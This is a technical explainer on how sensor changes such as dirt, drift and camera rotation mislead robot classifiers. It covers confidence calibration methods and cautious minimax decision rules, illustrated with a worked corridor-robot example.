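# How robots should act when their sensors change: classifier confidence, adaptation and cautious decision rules

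## How a sensor change misleads a robot's classifier

A robot that uses machine learning usually acts on the output of a classifier, a program that takes in a sensor reading and returns a class, such as "clear" or "blocked", with a probability. To build one, engineers collect readings, label each with what was in front of the sensor, and fit the program until its answers match the labels. The resulting relation between readings and the world holds for that sensor in the state it was in at the time. But lenses get dirty, bumps turn cameras by a few degrees, electronics age, and replacement sensors respond a little differently from the old ones. After a change like that, the same obstacle can produce a different reading, which the classifier can label "clear", causing the robot to drive into the obstacle.

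A sensor's state (clean, dirty, drifted, moved, replaced) is its sensor condition. A robot is rarely told when its sensor condition has changed. Statisticians, roboticists and AI safety researchers have all studied how it should act without this information, but they have not agreed on an answer.

### From the world to an action

*Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift* (Paudel, 2022) divides a robot's work into perception (understanding the surroundings), planning (working out how to reach the goal) and control (carrying out the movements). A slightly different division helps explain sensor changes. The sensor turns the state of the world into a reading, the classifier turns the reading into a class with a probability, and a decision rule turns the probability into an action. A sensor change alters only the first of these steps. The software that carries out the later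 steps stays the same, but its only information about the world is the reading, which is now wrong.

A sensor failure is easy to handle when it leaves no reading at all, but most failures still produce one. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) lists 26 ways a vehicle camera can fail, from the lens to the chip that processes the image. Only two always leave the car without a picture. The other 24, including dirt, condensation, a cracked lens and dead pixels, can leave the camera delivering an altered picture, which a classifier will process like any other.

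### What can happen to a sensor

Sensor changes can be sorted by cause or by effect. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by cause for cameras, radar and LiDAR (which measures distance with laser pulses). The causes are hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture. Mechanics and safety engineers need to know the cause, but only the effect on the reading matters to the classifier. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the effects of ten kinds of failure. The simplest is an offset, which adds the same amount to every reading, so that $x$ becomes $x + b$. A gain error multiplies every reading by the same factor, so that $x$ becomes $ax$; an ageing laser that sends out less light has a similar effect. Noise adds a new random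 error to each reading. Drift is an offset that grows with time, clipping cuts off high and low values, and a stuck sensor returns the same value whatever happens in front of it. Sensors inside the robot's body can fail in the same ways. For example, the failure simulator in *Failing Gracefully* (2026) includes noise and drift in the sensors that measure the position of a robot's joints.

Brandt and colleagues tested all ten failures, one input channel at a time, on models that estimate quantities such as heart rate or tyre temperature from other sensors. Each model did no better than always predicting the training-data average under at least one failure. In their opening example, an offset on one of six sensors throws the heart-rate estimate far off. They also note that faulty readings can stay inside the valid range, so a simple check for impossible values would miss them.

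Offset and noise look alike in a single reading, but averaging reduces only the noise. Averaging nine readings cuts independent noise to a third and leaves an offset unchanged. *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026) stress-tests a navigation method that checks the route with repeated scans and certifies a bound on the risk of collision. The certificate assumes that the errors of separate scans are independent given the true state of the place. With strong independent noise, the robot had no collisions in 54 scenarios but left 14 missions unfinished. With a lower noise setting but a bias that persisted from scan to scan, it finished none of 54, nearly always because it stopped at the verification step, and the certificate no longer held. A simpler method with a fixed number of scans finished 30 of the biased missions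 and collided in seven. The test is small, but any statistical guarantee that relies on independent errors fails to cover an error that repeats across readings.

*Beyond Task Success* (2026) simulates several forms of missing or blocked input to a robot's camera: a masked patch that hides part of the scene for a while, water drops that blur and bend fixed regions of the image for a whole run, frames that vanish with a probability of 40%, and frames that arrive late. The picture in a late frame is accurate but out of date.

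Moving a robot's camera changes every pixel of its image, even when the objects in view stay the same. *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026) measures how this affects vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. When the camera on the robot's wrist was turned by 10°, one such model, π0.5, lost about 40% of its usual successes, and at 20° it lost more than three quarters. The 10° turn hardly affected two other models, X-VLA and τ0. The size of a sensor change is therefore not enough to predict the damage, which depends on what the network has come to rely on.

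*CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) separates changes in what a robot sees from changes in where it has to go. The robot should move differently if someone moves the block, but if someone knocks the camera, it should move just as it would have before, even though the pictures look different. In simulated tests of ten robot programs, with five changes to the view and three to the scene, success rates fell by 4.4 to 9.9 percentage points. A change to the view lowered success by 5.4 points less when it came mid-movement than when it was there from the start of the instruction. The progress already made probably helped, since putting the arm back at its starting position removed the advantage. Even when a program completed the instruction despite the change, it was 5.0 to 16.8 points less likely to complete the next one, during which a knocked camera would still be out of place.

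Finally, replacing a sensor can make a robot perform worse, even when nothing is faulty and the new sensor is better in every technical respect. In *DexSkin*, Wistreich, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a gripper to turn a pen upright by touch. One version used commercial DIGIT sensors, in which a camera films the deformation of a soft gel. It succeeded in 20 of 20 trials with the gels in their training positions, but in none after the researchers swapped them around. A version that used the difference between each image and an image taken without contact succeeded in 20 of 20 trials with the swapped gels, so the swap had changed how the images looked without removing the information the gripper needed. With the team's own electronic skin, the gripper succeeded in 20 of 20 trials on the same task, in 13 after the skin was replaced with units from another production batch, and in 18 after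 a short calibration. Possenti and colleagues also list repairs, along with shocks, among the causes of sudden calibration faults.

### The corridor robot

In a simple example, a robot driving down a corridor must decide from a single sensor reading $x$ whether to drive on or stop. Readings follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 if the way is clear or 4 if it is blocked. Both cases are equally likely. The penalty is 100 for a collision, 1 for a needless stop and 0 for a correct decision.

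Suppose the robot has worked out from its reading that the way is blocked with probability $p$. Driving on then costs $100p$ on average, and stopping costs $1 - p$. Stopping is cheaper when $100p > 1 - p$, that is, when $p$ exceeds 1/101, or just under 1%. To turn this into a rule about readings one needs the odds of a block given $x$. As both cases are equally likely beforehand, the odds are simply the ratio of the two bell curves at $x$:

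$$\frac{P(\text{blocked} \mid x)}{P(\text{clear} \mid x)} = \frac{e^{-(x-4)^2/2}}{e^{-x^2/2}} = e^{4x-8}$$

A probability of 1/101 is the same as odds of 1 to 100. Setting $e^{4x-8} = 1/100$ gives $x = 2 - \ln(100)/4 \approx 0.85$. The optimal rule is therefore to stop whenever the reading is above about 0.85. If a collision and an unnecessary stop were equally bad, the threshold would be 2, halfway between the two means. Because a collision is much worse, the threshold is lower, closer to the readings of a clear corridor.

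The rule misses a block when a reading from the upper bell curve falls below 0.85, which happens in 0.08% of cases. It stops needlessly when a reading from the lower curve lands above 0.85, in about 20% of cases. The expected loss is the average cost of the rule's decisions, each cost weighted by its probability:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 100 \cdot 0.0008 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1 \cdot 0.20 \approx 0.14$$

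No other rule does better, as long as the readings follow those two curves. The presumed data model is the relation between the world and the readings that the designer assumed when optimising the rule.

Now dirt settles on the sensor and lowers every reading by 2. Readings are then around −2 in clear corridors and around 2 in blocked ones. The robot does not detect the change and still stops only above 0.85.

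| | Clean sensor | Dirty sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reading, way clear | 0 | −2 |
| Mean reading, way blocked | 4 | 2 |
| Blocks missed | 0.08% | 12.5% |
| Needless stops on a clear way | 20% | 0.2% |
| Expected loss per decision | 0.14 | 6.25 |

The robot now hits one obstacle in eight, and its expected loss is about 45 times what it was. A fairly small offset causes this. Brandt and colleagues measure offsets in standard deviations of the sensor's normal readings, up to a maximum of three. The dirt in the corridor produces an offset of about 0.3 of that maximum.

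Needless stops have almost disappeared, so on most days the robot runs more smoothly than before, and an operator who judged it by those stops would conclude that it had improved. If the dirt had instead raised every reading by 2, the robot would have stopped in front of nearly nine out of ten clear corridors and somebody would have complained within the hour, but the expected loss would have been only 0.44. The more harmful shift is therefore also harder to notice. This depends on the losses assigned in this example, but it should hold wherever the dangerous error is rare and the less harmful one is common.

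### When the same reading means something else

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) defines two special cases, described here with $x$ for the reading and $y$ for the class. In a covariate shift, the readings come in different proportions, but the probability of each class given a reading stays the same ($p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ does not). The paper's example is a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. In a label shift, the classes change in frequency, but each class still produces the same distribution of readings ($p(y)$ changes and $p(x \mid y)$ does not). The paper's example is a pedestrian detector that is moved to a country with more pedestrians.

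The corridor robot could live with either. Under label shift its loss cannot get far out of hand. If every corridor were clear it would lose 0.20 per decision, from needless stops alone; if every corridor had an obstacle it would lose 0.08, from collisions alone; any mixture lies between the two. Under covariate shift the rule does not even stop being optimal, because it depends on the reading only through $p(y \mid x)$, and that has stayed the same. The average loss may rise if doubtful readings become more common, but no other rule would do better on them. (A classifier that has learned from a finite set of examples is less lucky, since it may never have seen enough of the readings that have now become common.)

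Dirt on the sensor moves both bell curves, so $p(x \mid y)$ changes and this is not label shift. It also changes the odds of a block at reading $x$ from $e^{4x-8}$ to $e^{4x}$. At a reading of 0, the chance of a block rises from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 2. At 0.85, where the rule switches from driving to stopping, it rises from 1% to 97%. The covariate-shift assumption therefore fails at the readings that decide whether the robot drives or stops.

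Researchers do not agree on what to call this. Medical imaging has the same problem whenever a hospital buys a new scanner, and Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give it its own category, acquisition shift. They add a third variable, the real anatomy $Z$, which the image measures imperfectly. Different patients change $p(Z)$, whereas a different scanner changes $p(x \mid Z)$. Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, use the term measurement shift, meaning that the scene stays the same but the function that turns it into a reading changes. Some surveys instead classify new scanners under covariate shift. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) does so because a changed measuring function affects $x$, and *Causal Transfer in Medical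 Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanner differences under a definition that explicitly keeps $p(y \mid x)$ fixed.

The assumption that $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same after a sensor change can be true. It holds if the new scanner leaves some mark on every image, such as a tint or a texture, that the old one never produced. No new image could then have come from the old machine, so no old image has changed its meaning and a single $p(y \mid x)$ covers both. But the assumption is of little use in this case, because the training data contain nothing like the images that now arrive. The standard correction for covariate shift reweights each training example by how much more common its reading has become. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) notes that the variance of this estimate becomes very large or even infinite unless the old and new distributions are close together.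 Where the readings overlap, as they must when the reading is a single number, the assumption is false. Camera images from a real robot probably fall somewhere between these two cases. It is safer to treat a sensor change as a change in how the world produces readings, and to assume $p(y \mid x)$ is unchanged only when there is a reason to.

Such a reason is hard to find because the robot does not observe $y$. Amodei and colleagues call the covariate-shift assumption "very strong" and "untestable", and they worry most about its being untestable, since this can lead to silent failures. In use, the corridor robot receives readings without labels. It can record how often each reading occurs, but to find out what a reading now means, it would have to learn what was really there. If it has decided to drive on, it learns that an obstacle was there by hitting it.

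### Three answers

Researchers have proposed three ways to handle a sensor change. A designer can choose a fixed decision rule whose losses stay acceptable in every sensor condition considered. The robot can model how its sensor has changed and correct its readings or its classifier to match. Or it can use a runtime monitor, a component that signals when the robot's perception is no longer reliable, and switch to a fallback such as slowing down, stopping or calling a person.

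The standard for judging all three comes from Amodei and colleagues, who in 2016 described an imaginary cleaning robot trained on factory floors and then used in an office. They wrote that a model given data unlike its training data should often perform well, and should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask a human. The corridor robot with the dirty sensor fails to meet either requirement. It runs into an eighth of the obstacles it meets, and each time it had calculated a probability below 1 in 101 that the way was blocked.

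## Why classifiers stay confident when their readings change meaning

The corridor robot's classifier uses the correct formula for a clean sensor. A reading of $x$ gives log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of $4x - 8$ in favour of a block. At a reading of 0, the log-odds are −8, so the probability of a block is $1/(1+e^{8})$, about 0.03%, and the classifier reports "clear" with 99.97% confidence.

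Once dirt has lowered every reading by 2, the correct log-odds of a block are $4(x+2) - 8 = 4x$. At a reading of 0, the chance of a block is therefore 50%, but the classifier still outputs 99.97% "clear". Its log-odds, $4x - 8$, are too low by 8 at every reading, so it understates the odds of a block by a factor of $e^8$, or about 3,000.

A reading of 0 is not unusual. It is the most common reading from a clean sensor in a clear corridor, so the training data support the classifier's answer there better than almost anywhere else. Other sensor changes produce readings that never appeared in training, and a neural network can be overconfident about those too, for a different reason.

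### From scores to probabilities

A neural network that classifies its input first computes a score for each class, which can be any number. A step called softmax then turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

With two classes, the confidence in the higher-scoring class depends only on the gap $a$ between the scores and equals $1/(1+e^{-a})$. A gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. The corridor classifier has a gap of 8 at a reading of 0.

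The network's probabilities always add up to 1 over the classes the designer listed, so it cannot output "none of these". Google PAIR's *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* gives the example of a handwritten-digit classifier that labels a shoe as a "2" with 100% confidence.

How large the gap between class scores gets on unfamiliar inputs depends on the network. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the confidence of these networks approaches 100% as an input is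 multiplied by larger and larger numbers. The multiplication moves the input outwards in a straight line. A straight line cannot return to a region it has left, and the number of regions is finite, so the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. Each score then changes at a constant rate. The rates differ between classes, so the gap keeps growing and the confidence rises towards 100%.

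Suppose two scores start level, and one rises by 0.5 per unit of distance and the other by 0.3. Without the network learning anything new, the gap grows to 1 after 5 units (73% confidence), 5 after 25 units (99.3%) and 10 after 50 units (99.995%).

The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the region where the path ends. A gain error moves an input along such a path. But the theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, and a camera's pixel values can't, so a network's confidence on images has to be tested by experiment. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its average confidence was 95% on new photographs of the same kind and still 80% on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes.

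A radial basis function network becomes less confident far from its training examples because its scores fade to zero with distance. Hein and colleagues proved that its probabilities become nearly equal there. They also trained ordinary networks to give equal probabilities on images of random noise. This cut the confidence on images of house numbers from 80% to 26% without increasing errors on the original task, but the confidence on photographs of other objects stayed at 76%. A picture taken through a dirty lens is much more like the training photographs than like noise, so this training probably helps least with the pictures from a robot's dirty camera.

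### Measuring calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the classifier is right. Of all the decisions with a stated confidence of 80%, a calibrated classifier gets 80% right. The usual measure of the disagreement is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the decisions into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, ignores the sign, and averages over the bins in proportion to their size:

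$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share correct}_m - \text{average confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 100 decisions. Its confidence is 95% on 60 of them, and 54 of those (90%) are correct. Its confidence is 70% on the other 40, and 32 of those (80%) are correct. The ECE is $0.6 \cdot 0.05 + 0.4 \cdot 0.10 = 0.07$. Without the bins, the problem would be hard to see, because average confidence is 85% and overall accuracy is 86%.

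The same measure can be worked out for the corridor robot's classifier, if its answer is whichever class has the higher probability:

| | Clean sensor | Dirty sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence when the answer is "clear" | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| Share of "clear" answers that are right | 97.7% | 66.7% |
| Average confidence when the answer is "blocked" | 97.7% | 87.1% |
| Share of "blocked" answers that are right | 97.7% | over 99.9% |
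| ECE | 0 | 0.19 |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated when the sensor is clean. Dirt makes it underconfident when it answers "blocked" and overconfident when it answers "clear", which is the dangerous answer for this robot.

A low ECE is not enough to make a confidence figure useful. A robot that succeeds in 90% of its tasks could report 90% confidence every time and have an ECE of zero, without ever identifying a task that was about to fail. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a lower confidence than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods for the robot model π0.5, including one that always gave the same confidence. That method had the lowest ECE, 0.017, but an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The paper's own method had an ECE of 0.062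 and an AUROC of 0.876, which makes it more useful for deciding when to call for help.

Some robotics papers use "calibration" to mean how well uncertainty ranks tasks by success. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) measures it by the rank correlation between a task's uncertainty and its success rate. A robot whose stated confidence was 20 points too high on every task could still score perfectly on that measure.

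### Why corrections fitted on old data can fail on new data

Guo and colleagues argued in 2017 that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated. Zollo and Zemel (2025) describe in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* how this view later changed. Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that more accurate networks are generally better calibrated and easier to correct. Calibration on data that differ from the training data, which Ovadia and colleagues studied in 2019, is still a large problem for image classifiers. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), uncorrected networks trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures had expected calibration errors above 0.55 on sketches.

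**Temperature scaling** is the simplest correction. It divides every score by the same number $T$ before softmax, so the order of the classes stays the same. To find $T$, an engineer runs the trained network on fresh labelled examples and picks the value that gives the true labels the highest probability overall. With $T = 2$, a gap of 5 between two scores shrinks to 2.5, and the confidence falls from 99.3% to 92.4%.

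On clean readings the corridor classifier needs no correction, so the best $T$ is 1. No other value would fix its errors with the dirty sensor. At a reading of 0 the gap is 8 and should be 0, but dividing 8 by a finite $T$ never gives 0. At a reading of 2 the gap is 0, so the classifier reports a 50% chance of a block whatever $T$ is, although the true chance is 99.97%. The log-odds need a shift of 8, and temperature scaling can only stretch or shrink them. Platt scaling, a related method, fits an offset as well as a slope and could supply the shift, but only if somebody had labelled readings from the dirty sensor. Dividing by $T$ also can't stop a gap from growing without limit, so temperature scaling does not cure overconfidence far from the training data, as Hein and colleagues note.

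*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes a model that watches a robot's attempt at a task and outputs the probability that it succeeded. Chen fitted the temperature on separate validation data. The ECE was 0.032 on 268 new attempts by a familiar type of robot, but 0.148 on 459 attempts from laboratories, robots and cameras outside the robot training data, where the stated confidence was often too low. A change of data can therefore make a model underconfident as well as overconfident. It does not always harm calibration, since the ECE was 0.027 on 135 videos from the public, all with a clear outcome.

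**Ensembles** replace one network with several. Engineers train copies of the same design from different random starting weights, run every copy on each input and average the probabilities. The copies agree close to the training data because they were all trained to match the same labels. Training does little to constrain them further away, and according to Google PAIR they tend to give overconfident but different answers there. If two copies give 99% for "clear" and a third gives 2%, the average is 67%, which indicates that the classification is uncertain.

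The copies give a warning only when they disagree, and the corridor robot's copies would agree. They would all have learned from the same clean readings that 0 means "clear", so their average confidence would again be 99.97%. Even on unfamiliar inputs, the copies may disagree too little. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) point out in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* that the copies often converge to similar functions, and each one is another large network to train and run.

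**Bayesian methods** also average over many networks, but with weights. The exact method weights each possible setting of the network's parameters by its prior probability times how well it explains the training data, then averages the predictions of all the settings. This takes far too much computation for a large network, so engineers approximate it. Monte Carlo dropout repeats the prediction several times, switching off a different random selection of units each time, and treats the spread of the answers as uncertainty. A Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the trained parameters and draws alternative settings from it.

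Sinha and colleagues recommend the Bayesian approach for covariate shift, in which a reading keeps its meaning, but dirt on the sensor changes that meaning. More data from a clean sensor only make a Bayesian classifier more confident about what readings mean when the sensor is clean, unless its designer includes a dirty sensor among the possibilities. If the designer gives a dirty sensor a prior probability of 1%, the estimated chance of a block at a reading of 0 is 0.17%. This is five times the earlier figure but still well below the 1% at which the robot stops. The robot would stop at that reading only if the prior probability of dirt were at least about 7%.

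### Noise and ignorance

These methods must handle two kinds of uncertainty. One is noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, which a classifier can learn from ordinary training data. With a clean sensor, for example, a reading of 2 leaves a 50% chance of a block because the bell curves cross there, and more training data would not change that. The other is ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant data. The corridor classifier lacks data on what its readings mean when the sensor is dirty. A few dozen labelled readings from the dirty sensor would help, but another million clean readings would not.

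Softmax confidence is designed to express noise. Keller and colleagues note that a single model's confidence cannot, by design, include uncertainty about whether the model has learned the right function, although the two sometimes happen to rise and fall together. Robot models that generate movements with some randomness have the same problem. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, point out that generating several movements for the same picture and measuring how much they vary mainly captures the variability of one fixed model. They instead made small random changes to the model's weights and compared the resulting movements, which predicted failures better than repeated sampling did across all the distribution shifts in their simulated tests.

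Keller and colleagues measure ignorance more directly, as the distance between the current input and the training demonstrations inside the network. They can compute this distance separately for the camera, the instruction and the robot's own position to find which is unfamiliar. But distance cannot reveal that a familiar reading has changed its meaning. In the corridor example, a reading of 0 is as close to the training data as a reading can be, even when its meaning has changed.

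### Calibration in current robot models

A vision-language-action model has no list of classes such as "clear" and "blocked", so researchers have to decide what counts as its confidence. OpenVLA, a widely used open model, expresses each movement as seven tokens, one for each dimension, and softmax gives every token a probability. Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the chosen tokens before the robot's first movement and treated the average as the model's confidence that the whole task would succeed. They tested four models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, running 500 trials for each of 22 combinations of model and task group.

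The ECE ranged from 0.046 to 0.381, with the worst result from OpenVLA on the LIBERO-10 group, where it succeeded in 53% of trials. In most of the tests that followed confidence through a task, calibration improved until about the halfway point and then levelled off or got worse again. Zollo and Zemel explain the late decline by noting that the probabilities refer to the next movement, which can be quite certain even after the task has failed beyond repair. They also averaged the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction, which reduced the ECE, by up to about 40% for OpenVLA. This removes an error due to wording, but there is no reason to expect it to remove one that comes from the camera.

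Zollo and Zemel conclude that these models can already provide informative confidence signals, but Godwin's results in *CalVLA* (2026) cast doubt on this. Godwin tested whether OpenVLA was less confident during the LIBERO-10 attempts that it went on to fail. The AUROC was 0.45, no better than guessing. The two results are compatible, because Zollo and Zemel also found the worst calibration for this model and task group, but they show how much the conclusion depends on the tasks chosen. Averaging confidence over many steps may be part of the problem. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) reports that long stretches of smooth movement hide the brief spikes of uncertainty that accompany failure. Godwin then retrained the model on successful and failed attempts to make its confidence differ between them. The AUROC rose to 0.73, while the success rate fell from 58% to 55%.

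In all these tests the pictures resembled the training pictures. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, and its successes fell from 57 in 100 attempts to 17. They then tested whether the model's movements became less stable shortly before a failure by shifting the image slightly several times and comparing the resulting movements. This instability had an AUROC of 0.496 for telling the steps just before a failure from earlier ones, about what chance would give. They did not measure calibration, but their result means that a model can fail most of the time without its movements becoming noticeably less stable before a failure.

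Huang and colleagues measured calibration under changed cameras, lighting and sensor noise. Averaged over seven kinds of change, the ECE was low, at 0.031 for a version of OpenVLA and 0.043 for π0.5. But they refitted the final correction for each set of changed tasks, using attempts they had labelled as successes or failures. The study therefore shows that confidence can be corrected once somebody has recorded how the robot performs under the new conditions, and a robot whose lens has just got dirty has no such record. With a changed camera, the OpenVLA version completed only about 3% of its tasks, and the ECE before the first movement was 0.002, but predicting a 3% chance of success every time would have done about as well. Even with the refitting, π0.5 had a high penalty for confident errors under changed lighting, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a small number of overconfident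 failures.

### From an overconfident class to a harmful act

An overconfident classifier does damage only when something acts on its output. At a reading of 0, the corridor robot's planner receives a 0.03% chance of a block. It calculates an expected loss of 0.03 for driving on and 1 for stopping, so it drives on. The true chance is 50%, which makes the expected loss 50 for driving on and 0.5 for stopping. The planner's arithmetic is correct, so checking its code would not reveal a fault.

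A planner that receives only the class and treats it as fact does worse than one that uses the probability. It drives on at every reading below 2, where "clear" is the more probable answer, so it loses the safety margin that came from stopping at a 1% risk. With a clean sensor, it would hit 2.3% of obstacles, compared with 0.08% for the planner that uses the probability. With the dirty sensor, it would hit half of them, compared with one in eight, and its expected loss per decision would be 25 instead of 6.25.

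Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should judge a perception error by its effect on the whole robot, and build safeguards that keep the error from causing an accident. Their example is a delivery drone that fails to detect a pedestrian. A vision-language-action model often has no separate planner where engineers could add such a safeguard, because the same network turns images into movements. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a study of how these models recover from mistakes, describes a simulated robot that tried to pick up a black bowl, missed, and then carried its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate.

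## The case for one rule that holds up across sensor conditions

An overconfident classifier does less damage if the rule that acts on its output allows for the classifier being wrong about the sensor. The designer of the corridor robot cannot keep the sensor clean forever, but can choose a stopping threshold that allows for dirt. Such a rule is consistent, meaning that its losses stay acceptable whether the sensor is clean or dirty.

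The main advantage of a single rule is that the robot does not have to identify its sensor's condition. A robot that adapts or switches to a fallback must first detect that its sensor is dirty, and it may keep driving while it does so. If the corridor robot kept using its original rule during that time, it would have a collision in about one corridor in 16. The first collision would be good evidence of dirt, but it would come too late to prevent that collision.

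Engineers can also test a fixed rule before anyone relies on it, by smearing the lens, tilting the camera or swapping the sensor and counting the collisions each time. The results still apply a year later if the sensor is in a condition they tried. If a robot adapts in use, its behaviour gradually changes from what they tested. Adding a monitor adds another part that can fail, possibly for the same reason as the rest. Amodei and colleagues warn that a safety check that relies on a trained system, such as a check that the route is clear, can fail silently when the data change. They also describe a fixed rule that protects a robot helicopter while it learns. Whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground, a hard-coded manoeuvre takes over from its learned controls. They add that this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand.

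### The corridor robot with a clean or a dirty sensor

Suppose the designer considers two conditions, a clean sensor and one with enough dirt to lower every reading by 2. The simplest consistent rule is to stop every time. The robot then never collides, but it incurs a loss of 1 whenever the way is clear. The way is clear half the time, so the average loss is 0.5 per decision in both conditions. This rule doesn't use the sensor, so a rule that does is worth having only if its average loss is lower.

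If the robot stops above a threshold $t$, its expected loss with a clean sensor is

$$L(t) = 50\,\Phi(t-4) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1-\Phi(t)\bigr)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The first term is the cost of missed obstacles and the second the cost of needless stops. Lowering every reading by 2 has the same effect as raising the threshold by 2, so the loss with the dirty sensor is $L(t+2)$. At the original threshold of 0.85, the two losses are 0.14 and 6.25. As the threshold comes down, the first loss rises and the second falls, and they meet at about −0.5, where both are about 0.35. This is the worst-case or minimax rule: no other rule has a smaller loss in its worse condition.

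| Rule | Obstacles missed (clean / dirty) | Needless stops on a clear way (clean / dirty) | Expected loss (clean / dirty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop above 0.85 | 0.08% / 12.5% | 20% / 0.2% | 0.14 / 6.25 |
| Stop above −0.5 | under 0.001% / 0.6% | 69% / 7% | 0.35 / 0.35 |
| Always stop | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 0.50 / 0.50 |

The middle row shows that, with a clean sensor, the cautious robot stops in front of more than two thirds of clear corridors, and its loss is two and a half times that of the original rule. Whether the cautious rule is still the better choice depends on how often the sensor is dirty. If the probability of dirt is $q$, the original rule loses $0.14 + 6.11q$ on average, which exceeds the cautious rule's 0.35 once $q$ is above about 3.4%. A designer who is not confident that the sensor is clean at least 97% of the time should therefore prefer the cautious rule. A single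 collision adds as much loss as the cautious rule's extra losses over nearly 500 decisions with a clean sensor.

### What "consistent" can mean

A robot can also be consistent by taking the same action in the same situation, whatever the state of its sensor. Pakdamansavoji tested for this with a knocked camera. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) train robot models for it directly. They disturb the model's input, for example with noise, dead pixels or a rotated image, and penalise the model if its movement no longer matches the one a human demonstrated for the undisturbed input. They reason that the disturbance changes neither the physical world nor the task, so the best action stays the same.

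The corridor robot with a threshold of −0.5 is not consistent in this sense, because it stops in front of 69% of clear corridors when its sensor is clean and 7% when it is dirty. Always stopping would be consistent but wasteful. A less wasteful way is to find a measurement that the sensor change doesn't affect, as Wistreich and colleagues did by subtracting an image taken without contact. If the corridor robot could subtract a recent reading from a corridor it knew to be clear, the offset would cancel.

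"Consistent" can also mean that the robot keeps the same decision from one moment to the next. The cautious rule makes this less likely in front of a clear corridor with a clean sensor. Two successive readings with independent noise lead to different decisions 32% of the time at a threshold of 0.85, and 43% of the time at the cautious threshold of −0.5, because more readings fall close to the cautious threshold. Engineers can reduce the flipping by averaging several readings, or by using one threshold for stopping and a lower one for setting off again. Neither method removes a sensor offset. A robot whose sensor is stuck makes the same decision every time, and if the sensor is stuck at a low reading, the robot will keep driving into things.

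As defined at the start, "consistent" means that the robot's losses stay acceptable, though its behaviour may vary with the condition of its sensor.

### Training for the worst condition

With one reading and two bell curves, a designer can find the minimax threshold on paper. A camera image has far too many pixels for that, so engineers build the same goal into training. Ordinary training looks for the network parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss on the training data. Distributionally robust optimisation looks for the parameters with the lowest loss in the worst of several cases:

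$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\bigl[\ell(\theta; x, y)\bigr]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example, $Q$ is one possible distribution of readings and classes, and $\mathcal{Q}$, the uncertainty set, contains all the distributions the designer wants to prepare for.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use a version that suits sensor conditions. They divide the training data into known groups and let $\mathcal{Q}$ contain every mixture of them. The loss on a mixture is an average of the losses on its groups, so it can't exceed the loss on the worst group, and training only has to track the loss on each group. The network doesn't receive the group label as an input, just as a robot isn't told when its lens is dirty.

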